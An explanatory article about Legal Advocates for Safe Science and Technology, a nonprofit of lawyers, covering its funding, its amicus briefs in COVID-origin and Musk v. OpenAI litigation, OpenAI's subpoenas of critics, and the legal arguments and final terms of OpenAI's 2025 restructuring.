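# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and AI accountability

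## What is LASST, and who funds it?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) is a small American nonprofit of lawyers who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The litigator Tyler Whitmer founded it in 2024. It files briefs in other people's lawsuits, writes to state attorneys general and searches public records. It is known mostly for its role in the dispute over the future of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

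OpenAI began as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"). Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit later set up and controlled a business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that business into a company whose directors must also weigh investors' financial interests, and LASST helped organize the opposition. OpenAI completed a revised version of this plan on October 28, 2025, subject to conditions it had agreed on with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

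### People and methods

LASST is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, with the tax number (EIN) 99-1345705. *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology Inc*, an online copy of the tax agency's register, dates the ruling to March 2024 and lists a New York address in care of Whitmer. Before that, Whitmer was a partner at the trial firm Quinn Emanuel for many years. Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich also sign LASST's work. Rashkovich, its senior counsel, came from the Technology Enforcement Division of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, according to a contributor profile at Tech Policy Press.

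LASST's job advertisement *Lawyer* (2026) describes a small, fully remote team of employees and contractors, and offers a litigator $150,000 to $180,000 a year. The duties include "impact litigation", meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law for everyone. Most of the examples on LASST's donation page cost less than impact litigation, and all of them fall under four methods.

The first is the amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, which someone who is not a party to a case files to inform the decision. It can put facts and arguments before a judge at a fraction of the cost of suing, but the judge is free to ignore them, and the filer has no right of appeal. LASST helped write the amicus brief that Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

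LASST also writes to regulators, most prominently through Not for Private Gain, the coalition it helped organize to press the two attorneys general about OpenAI. It searches corporate and government records, such as the filings of Musk's AI company, xAI, and makes requests under the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. It also follows court rulings, which helps it see where a brief might still influence a judge. The cases it names include *Mobley v. Workday*, which it reads as a precedent on who is responsible for the actions of AI agents, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

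### Why attorneys general matter

Letters to attorneys general can be effective against OpenAI because of charity law. A charity has no owners. It receives donations and tax advantages on the understanding that its assets serve a stated public purpose. OpenAI wrote that commitment into its founding documents. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve Public Good* quotes a letter in which a California deputy attorney general reminded the company that its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose."

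The people who run a charity owe it a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests, or a purpose, ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue if the directors fail. Directors of a nonprofit owe it to the beneficiaries of the nonprofit's mission. When the beneficiaries are "all of humanity", there is no obvious plaintiff, so the state's attorney general enforces the duty on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to two attorneys general because it is a Delaware entity headquartered in California.

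A public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, is a for-profit company with a public benefit written into its charter, which its directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. In 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, Whitmer explained that even if a PBC copied the nonprofit's mission word for word into its charter, its directors would still have to balance that mission against shareholders' interests, and they would owe no special duty to the people the mission is for.

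Enforcement changes as well. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast pointed out that attorneys general cannot sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Only shareholders can, and they have little reason to sue a company for favoring them. According to 80,000 Hours, there is no reported case of a shareholder winning such a suit in the more than ten years since Delaware passed its PBC statute. A state can still bargain for its own enforcement powers as a condition of letting a charity restructure.

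### The COVID-origins briefs

LASST's biotechnology work has involved lawsuits over the origin of COVID-19. People who fell ill, and relatives of people who died, have sued EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit scientific organization, claiming that the virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose research they say EcoHealth funded. LASST considers the leak theory credible but takes no formal position on it. It got involved because it was worried about the reasons judges were giving for dismissing the cases, and was not trying to change who won.

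LASST filed its first brief in a New York state appeals court, in *McKinniss v. EcoHealth Alliance*. The plaintiffs' claims included strict liability, which makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The trial court dismissed that claim, reasoning that "laboratory accidents are rare", that a laboratory is the right place for research, that reasonable care can remove the danger, and that the value of coronavirus research outweighs the risk. LASST feared that later courts would read this as barring strict liability for all scientific research, however reckless.

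The brief responded that research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic carries a real risk of causing one, and that the dangers of some of this work almost certainly exceed the benefits. It also argued that accidents are more common than people suppose and that new technology is making them more likely. LASST asked the appeals court to leave room for judges to decide case by case. Three specialists, Marc Lipsitch, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos, joined the brief. All had served on a task force of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the brief relied heavily on the task force's report on pathogen research. Quinn Emanuel, Whitmer's former firm, represented them for free.

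LASST argues for using the courts because federal regulation has a gap. The May 2024 federal policy on enhanced pathogens covered only government-funded research. A separate federal program covers private laboratories, but it applies to a list of known agents that officials update every two years, so a newly engineered pathogen may not be on it. The main legal pressure on a privately funded lab is therefore the threat of having to pay damages.

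LASST wants strict liability for work on these pathogens "at an inappropriate biosafety level", meaning with too little containment. But courts tend to reserve strict liability for dangers that care cannot remove, so if better containment would have made the work safe, the fault looks more like ordinary carelessness.

A federal court made much the same point in a related case. Susan Heath, whose husband died of COVID-19 in 2021, sued EcoHealth for negligence and strict liability, and LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos were amici in the appeal. On September 17, 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of both claims in *Heath v. EcoHealth All.* (2025). The negligence claim failed because Heath had said in her own complaint that EcoHealth had no control over the Wuhan institute.

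On strict liability, the judges found that Heath had plausibly alleged only that EcoHealth funded coronavirus research in general. Heath had not alleged that the money went to "gain-of-function" experiments, which make a pathogen more dangerous. That was enough to decide the issue, but the judges added that biomedical research is common and valuable, that reasonable care can eliminate its risks, and that Heath had implicitly conceded this by claiming negligence.

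That is close to the reasoning LASST had objected to in *McKinniss*, and the judges did not discuss the amici's arguments. But the ruling does limited damage to LASST's cause, because it is a summary order, which sets no precedent, and it concerns a funder. A case against a laboratory that enhanced a pathogen itself and then let it escape would involve different facts. Heath then petitioned the US Supreme Court, whose docket reproduces the order in *Heath v EcoHealth Appendix* (2025).

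### The money

Public records account for only part of LASST's funding. They identify one large donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives to many AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund recruits outside evaluators to estimate how much good extra money would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator, and an algorithm combines those decisions with the estimates to recommend grants, which he can adjust.

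The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $278,000 for LASST. It also recommended $29,000 for a separate project, Legal Safety Lab, with LASST as the charity receiving the money on its behalf. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended a further $150,000 for LASST, including a $50,000 matching pledge payable only if other donors also gave. The fund warned in both years that some recommendations might never become grants, so these figures don't show how much LASST received. The fund planned to announce its next round through the fall of 2026.

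LASST's Form 990, the annual tax return for US charities, suggests that it has other donors. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and...*, a data company's summary of the filing for 2024, puts revenue at $756,000 and assets at $668,000. It lists three officers, one paid $30,000 and two unpaid. Even if all the money recommended in 2024 had arrived that year, including Legal Safety Lab's share, roughly $450,000 must have come from elsewhere. The donors' identities are not public because charities like LASST may withhold names from the public copy of the return. Small gifts account for very little of the money, judging by one fundraiser on LASST's donation page, which had raised $490 from five supporters.

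LASST still had most of its first year's money, which made it comfortable for a new organization but not rich. The salary it advertised in 2026 would use up all of the 2025 recommendation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

LASST's funding became a legal question in 2025, when OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit. A party to a lawsuit can serve subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, on people outside it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that by mid-October at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI had received subpoenas. The recipients called them overly broad and a form of intimidation.

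*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025), a report for The Verge, lists LASST among the subpoenaed nonprofits, along with Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a one-person watchdog group. Many of the subpoenas included questions about links to Musk, as well as requests for the name of every funder the recipient had ever had and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's restructuring.

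OpenAI reportedly also demanded everything LASST had on two California bills. SB 1047 was an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501 might have barred OpenAI's conversion. Field reports the demand but does not include a reply from LASST.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas. He wrote that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for financial gain and that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk and Encode were connected. The other groups had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds Kwon's point that having a sheriff deliver such papers is standard procedure, and Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that Kwon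 played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. By that logic, LASST was a more natural target than most, since it had helped write the brief Kwon cited.

The critics objected more to OpenAI's other requests and suspected motives than to its question about Musk. OpenAI asked Encode for any communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to a news account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said this was easy to answer because no such documents existed. But OpenAI also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and "imply that Elon is behind all of them."

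Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm its opponents with paperwork in the weeks before the attorneys general decided. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for. He told Field that insurers then refused to cover the group, and that at least one explicitly gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason.

Some doubts came from people with less at stake. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit, and noted that a small nonprofit faces heavy legal fees whether it complies or resists. In August, a judge in the case had said the court was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could gather for part of its case, after seeing the scope of OpenAI's efforts. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", but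 agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us".

OpenAI later made a broader argument about funding. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the company's attorney Ann O'Leary says the public should know whether the backers of these groups own stakes in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question about LASST, but it can be only partly answered. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The fund's lists also include money for Encode in both years and for The Midas Project in 2024, so at least three of the subpoenaed groups had a backer in common. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic does not show that he directed what any of them argued. Nothing in the public funding record connects LASST to Musk, but the record cannot rule out a connection because more than half of LASST's 2024 revenue is unattributed.

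Still, a wish to trace Musk's money explains only part of what OpenAI asked for. AB 501 concerned the restructuring, but SB 1047 concerned safety rules, and Newsom had vetoed it before OpenAI announced its restructuring plan. LASST's documents on SB 1047 would have shown OpenAI much about how its critics lobby, but probably little about Musk that a direct question about funding would not. The subpoenas remained a concern after the restructuring. *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, includes them among the reasons nonprofit leaders give for their unease about the charity that now controls OpenAI.

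## What did LASST argue against OpenAI's restructuring?

LASST mainly argued that the restructuring would leave nobody with both the power and the legal duty to stop OpenAI's business from putting profit ahead of the mission. It made this case with others, first through a court brief that Whitmer worked on for Encode in December 2024, then by signing two open letters from Not for Private Gain in April and May 2025.

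### The structure LASST defended

According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders thought by 2019 that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, far more than donations could bring in. So they set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money. They chose a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners can write almost any rules they like into its operating agreement.

OpenAI used that freedom to tie the business to the charity. The nonprofit managed the LLC through an intermediary it wholly owned, so it could give the business direct orders. The operating agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the OpenAI Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". In the Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.

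OpenAI also capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit was to govern AGI, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. Most of the nonprofit's directors could not hold a financial stake in the business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described most of these arrangements to Congress in May 2023 as safeguards that kept the company focused on its mission. LASST and its allies later quoted that testimony against the restructuring. They had to rely on public descriptions because OpenAI kept the operating agreement confidential.

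Under OpenAI's plan of December 27, 2024, the LLC would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would no longer be in control, but it would hold some of the shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI gave mostly financial reasons for restructuring. It said that its competitors were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that investors wanted conventional shares. It also said the plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. Fortune (2024) pointed out that investors would get none of the financial benefits of AGI under the old terms, and that a more traditional structure was likely to change both that and any limit on their returns.

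### Encode's brief

On the same day, Encode asked the federal court hearing Musk's lawsuit to accept its brief. Whitmer, of the firm Raines Feldman Littrell, signed Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) as one of its lawyers. LASST's name is not on the signature page, though LASST says it "helped write" the brief.

Encode supported only one part of Musk's case, his request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have blocked the restructuring during the lawsuit. Judges have to consider the public interest when such an order would affect people outside the case, so Encode could ignore Musk's own grievances and argue about what the public stood to lose.

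Its strongest argument was about legal duty. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals". The directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty to the public. Encode also argued that the restructuring would have two practical costs to safety. First, a company that needs to earn a return could hardly keep the Charter's promise to stop competing and help a rival. Second, Altman had written in a 2022 text message that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety", and the nonprofit could not do this after giving up control.

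Encode also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. It based this on OpenAI's warning to investors that money might mean little after AGI, and on Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once". This argument is weaker because it depends on a forecast. If several companies build AGI at around the same time, control over one company's AGI would be extremely valuable but not priceless.

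### The April letter

On April 17, 2025, the coalition made its argument in an open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), to the attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, who could act on their own authority. Whitmer signed for LASST. The other signatories included three Nobel laureates (Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz) and ten former OpenAI employees.

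LASST started from the wording of OpenAI's mission, which does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. It argued that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard and had benefited from the promise, but it did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

In response to OpenAI's need for capital, LASST argued that OpenAI's existing structure was always going to make it somewhat less competitive, and that raising more money serves the mission only if the world is better off with OpenAI in the lead. LASST doubted that it was, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of the company's computing power to a safety team. In its view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals was OpenAI's legal duty to humanity, which the restructuring would remove. LASST added that if OpenAI was worried about China, it could help another American company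 or the government.

That answer is incomplete, because the Charter also says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to have influence, and a nonprofit would have little influence through full control of a company that nobody will fund. OpenAI's lawyers made this point in a May 15 letter to Bonta, which the newsletter Obsolete obtained. They wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the structure. Obsolete noted that Bloomberg had earlier described one of those rounds as oversubscribed.

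The coalition had a better reply on the details. It said investors had complained about the complicated capped profits, but OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the nonprofit to give up control. Events soon supported this argument. After OpenAI agreed in May to keep the nonprofit in control in some form, Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

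The signatories were also not persuaded by the promise that the restructuring would make the nonprofit richer. They argued that the nonprofit already owned a valuable interest in the business, which it would exchange for shares, and that OpenAI had not put a price on the control the nonprofit would lose. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

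Under settled law, the nonprofit's assets must serve its mission. Whether money could serve that mission better than control is a matter of judgment, and the coalition thought that no amount could replace the influence the nonprofit already had. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) later put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion, which could pay for a great deal of safety research.

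LASST asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to stop the restructuring plan. It also wanted them to strengthen the nonprofit's board by ensuring it had its own staff and budget, technical expertise, regular information from management, and a majority of directors with no personal interest in the business. LASST said that any director who had compromised the board's decision on the restructuring should be removed.

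### The May letter

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The LLC would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure.

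LASST disagreed. Whitmer and Dong signed a follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), released ten days later, with Nathan Calvin of Encode, the former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on PBCs. OpenAI had published few details, so they assessed what Delaware law would produce if the company made no special arrangements. They compared six safeguards under the old structure and the two plans:

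| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Capped profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
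| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The letter focused on the first two safeguards. Its argument covered the duties of the PBC's directors, then the nonprofit's control over them, and then the attorneys general.

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's public benefit, and the interests of people the company affects. Directors chosen by the nonprofit have the same duty as directors chosen by investors. If the nonprofit fired directors for favoring profit, their replacements would also have that duty and might make the same decision.

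The balancing duty is settled law, and it lets a PBC's directors put safety first but does not require them to. Section 365 protects any informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Directors would therefore probably be safe from a lawsuit whether they delayed a lucrative product over a serious safety concern or released it after weighing that concern. This makes the duty looser than 80,000 Hours suggested in introducing its interview with Whitmer, where it said that PBC directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits".

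The second step of the argument was that shareholders with a majority of the votes can elect directors and approve or reject major transactions, but do not run the company. The letter quoted the Delaware Supreme Court on this. At the time, it was unclear whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that it would, and Whitmer welcomed this but called it "a far cry from the direct control of the LLC the nonprofit has today".

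Even shareholders would find it hard to sue over the balancing duty. Under section 367, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company. At the $300 billion valuation the coalition used, that meant $6 billion in shares. If OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares would be enough, but the protection for directors would still make such a case hard to win.

The restructuring would weaken the attorneys general's influence over the business but not end it. They would keep their authority over the nonprofit, so they could press its board to use its votes or to sue, as a large shareholder presumably could. But they could not make the nonprofit use powers it no longer had.

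### An unsafe model, about to be released

Whitmer gave 80,000 Hours an example of the difference. Suppose OpenAI's business is about to release a model that appears unsafe. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit manages the company and can order it to stop.

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have been a shareholder without control. It could have objected, and sued if it held enough shares, but it would have had no say over who ran the PBC.

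Under the May 2025 plan, the nonprofit could choose the PBC's directors and hope that they stopped the release of a dangerous model. Whitmer compared this to choosing who holds a lever instead of holding it. If the directors allowed the release, the nonprofit could replace them, but perhaps too late to prevent it. The nonprofit could also sue, but Delaware courts defer heavily to directors' business decisions, and a case can take years. Whitmer argued that a court can't undo a release once it has happened.

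In reply, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit would control the PBC just as it controlled the LLC, though they accepted that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's power to replace directors might well be enough in an ordinary dispute over strategy, because directors who want to keep their seats will listen, but Whitmer's example is an emergency in which the nonprofit may have only days to act.

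### What the coalition asked for

The letter's first request was that the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, state that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. This would restore the priority the LLC agreement had given the mission.

The coalition also wanted that duty to be enforceable, and proposed two ways to do this. OpenAI could give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the LLC, including the power to fire executives and directors, and protect those powers from later amendment. The attorneys general could then hold the business to its duty through the nonprofit, as before. Alternatively, the certificate could set up a separate enforcement system. Whitmer said this would need a body with no ties to OpenAI, a reason to defend the public and enough money to take on one of the world's largest companies. Whitmer found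 it hard to imagine such a body being as powerful as the attorneys general.

Whitmer was also unsure how far the first request could go. Delaware lets companies put almost anything in a certificate as long as it doesn't contradict state law, but state law requires PBC directors to balance competing interests. Whitmer thought a certificate could put "a really heavy thumb on the scale" for the mission, especially on the safety of new models, though shareholders might challenge it and there were few court decisions to go by. The final terms took a similar approach, requiring directors to put the mission first on safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*.

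Whitmer saw one possible advantage in the PBC. Its certificate would be public, so outsiders could for the first time read the rules that bound the business.

The letter said little about the profit caps or the ownership of AGI. Its signatories thought giving these up could transfer extraordinary wealth from the public to investors, but they considered an enforceable duty to the mission more important.

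### How durable is a PBC?

A promise in a certificate holds only while the certificate is in effect. LASST published a relevant finding about xAI in August 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), which relies on LASST's research, reports that xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, the next month. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in May 2024.

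LASST found in xAI's corporate filings that the company had stopped being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Few people seem to have noticed the change. As late as May 2025, a year after it happened, xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in its court case against OpenAI. That same month, Altman named xAI as one of the AI companies that had made the PBC the standard structure.

Nevada's rules should have made the change easier to spot, since a missing social impact report could have been a clue. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that a benefit corporation there must have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish the results.

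LASST concluded that organizing as a PBC "is not a robust way to ensure safe AI systems". The finding shows that a leading AI company can give up the status without the public noticing for more than a year. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the nonprofit could vote against such a change if it really had voting control. Delaware's chapter on PBCs sets no special barrier to dropping the status, so those votes would matter a great deal.

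### What depends on the directors

The coalition had strong legal support for its account of what each kind of director owes and who can sue. Its claim that the restructuring would make OpenAI less safe also assumes that the PBC's board would yield to investors and that the nonprofit's board would intervene if it had the power.

SoftBank's reaction is some evidence for the first prediction. It had invested $30 billion in OpenAI, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Obsolete reports that after the May announcement, SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. SoftBank apparently did not expect the nonprofit's control to get in its way.

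The second prediction is harder to support. The nonprofit's board did use its full legal control in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but it reinstated him after he threatened to rebuild OpenAI at Microsoft and about 90% of the staff backed him. A former employee told Obsolete that the board in 2025 was packed with people loyal to Altman and could not act as an independent check. A board like that might not stop an unsafe model under any of the three structures. The April letter's requests for independent directors with their own staff and information addressed this problem more directly than a new clause in the PBC's certificate could.

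## What came of the campaign, and how much was LASST's doing?

OpenAI's critics never got a court to rule against the restructuring, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI accept conditions far stricter than anything in its December 2024 plan. LASST probably helped, but it was one of several groups trying to influence a review that Delaware had already begun.

### The courts

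On March 4, 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland refused to block the restructuring before trial (Fortune, 2025). The judge had to weigh Musk's chance of winning, the harm he would suffer without an order, fairness to both sides and the public interest.

Musk fell short on the first of these. He argued that his early donations had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use the money for an agreed purpose. The judge called his emails with OpenAI's founders "highly suggestive", but she also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She wrote that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

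The judge granted Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), agreeing to consider the brief that Whitmer worked on. But the brief was mainly about the public interest, and she held that the public interest depended on whether there was a trust. If there was one, preventing a breach would serve the public. Encode could not help her decide whether a trust existed, because that depended on what Musk and OpenAI's founders had promised one another years earlier.

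Judge Gonzalez Rogers did offer to hold an early trial, in the fall of 2025, citing the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers denies Elon Musk’s motion for preliminary injunction v. OpenAI* (2025). Her words support the reading that an unlawful conversion would do harm and that a trial should establish whether this one was unlawful. Some AI safety advocates went further and took the offer as a signal that she thought the restructuring was unlawful.

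The judge later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees, writing that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. By then she was deciding whether to dismiss parts of Musk's case, which depends mostly on whether the complaint makes valid legal claims. Courts normally hear facts from insiders as testimony, which the other side can challenge. The attorneys general were not restricted in this way, and ten former employees had signed the coalition's April letter to them.

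Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jurors did not rule on the merits.

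Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment both failed because he filed them too late. The jurors therefore never considered whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its staff. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

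The verdict therefore neither supports nor undermines LASST's argument about OpenAI's duty to the public. It also doesn't affect the powers of the attorneys general, which come from charity law rather than from Musk's donations.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI dates from October 27, 2025. Delaware announced its terms the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025). The two states' conditions largely match.

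The PBC's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. On other matters, the directors can still balance the mission against profit. LASST and its allies regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where mission and profit could also conflict.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit. It can require safety measures and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The SSC already had this power. California's memorandum states that the committee "has and will continue to have" it, and cites a board document of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when the restructuring closed. The states made the power harder to weaken quietly by requiring OpenAI to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval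 right" over the PBC's safety decisions, and to warn California before making material changes to the committee's authority.

The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. While the nonprofit holds those shares, the PBC also needs its written approval to change the stated mission or sell material assets. The nonprofit's board can give up the shares.

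OpenAI also has to keep the states informed. The PBC must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's lawyers every quarter. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. California can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general's consent to these changes, so if OpenAI went ahead despite the state's objections, the state might have to go to court.

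Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer and Dong signed for LASST, compares the result with what came before:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints PBC directors and can halt releases |
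| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Through the nonprofit and the agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion (9–19%) | $130 billion (26%), plus a warrant |

The promise to stop competing is weaker than it appears in the table. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. But the promise is not in the PBC's certificate, and LASST and its allies concluded that it would have to be there to legally bind the company.

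### What 26% is worth

A 26% stake valued at $130 billion implies that the company was worth $500 billion (130 ÷ 0.26). In January 2025, the press had reported that the nonprofit's planned stake was worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money.

The dollar figures overstate the improvement because OpenAI's value rose in the meantime. At a valuation of $500 billion, a 9% stake would have been worth $45 billion and a 19% stake $95 billion, so the increase in the nonprofit's percentage accounts for between $35 billion and $85 billion of its $130 billion stake.

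It is harder to say whether the nonprofit did better than under the old profit caps, because OpenAI had not disclosed the caps' current levels. It also had not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get from its warrant, a right to extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. LASST and its allies worried that the warrant would give the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed when the public needed caution.

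The stake also partly protects the directors the nonprofit appoints. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share votes and the nonprofit opposes a removal, the two-thirds must come from the other 74% of shares, so about 90% of those would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74).

In such a vote, a removal the nonprofit opposed could not succeed without Microsoft's support. Microsoft owns 27% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Owners other than Microsoft and the nonprofit together hold only 47%.

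This protection would weaken if the nonprofit sold shares to pay for its grants. It has announced $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" (work to help society withstand AI's risks). Selling $25 billion in shares at the October valuation would cut its stake to 21%, and the share of other investors needed to remove a director would drop to about 84%. Whitmer thought the nonprofit might find a way to raise the money without selling.

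### Was it a good deal?

LASST and its allies called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Page Hedley, who helped organize the coalition, called the mission-only rule and the SSC's powers two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

They most regretted the loss of nonprofit governance of AGI, which they called a "poignant loss." Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI until 2032, and Microsoft can independently sell products based on it.

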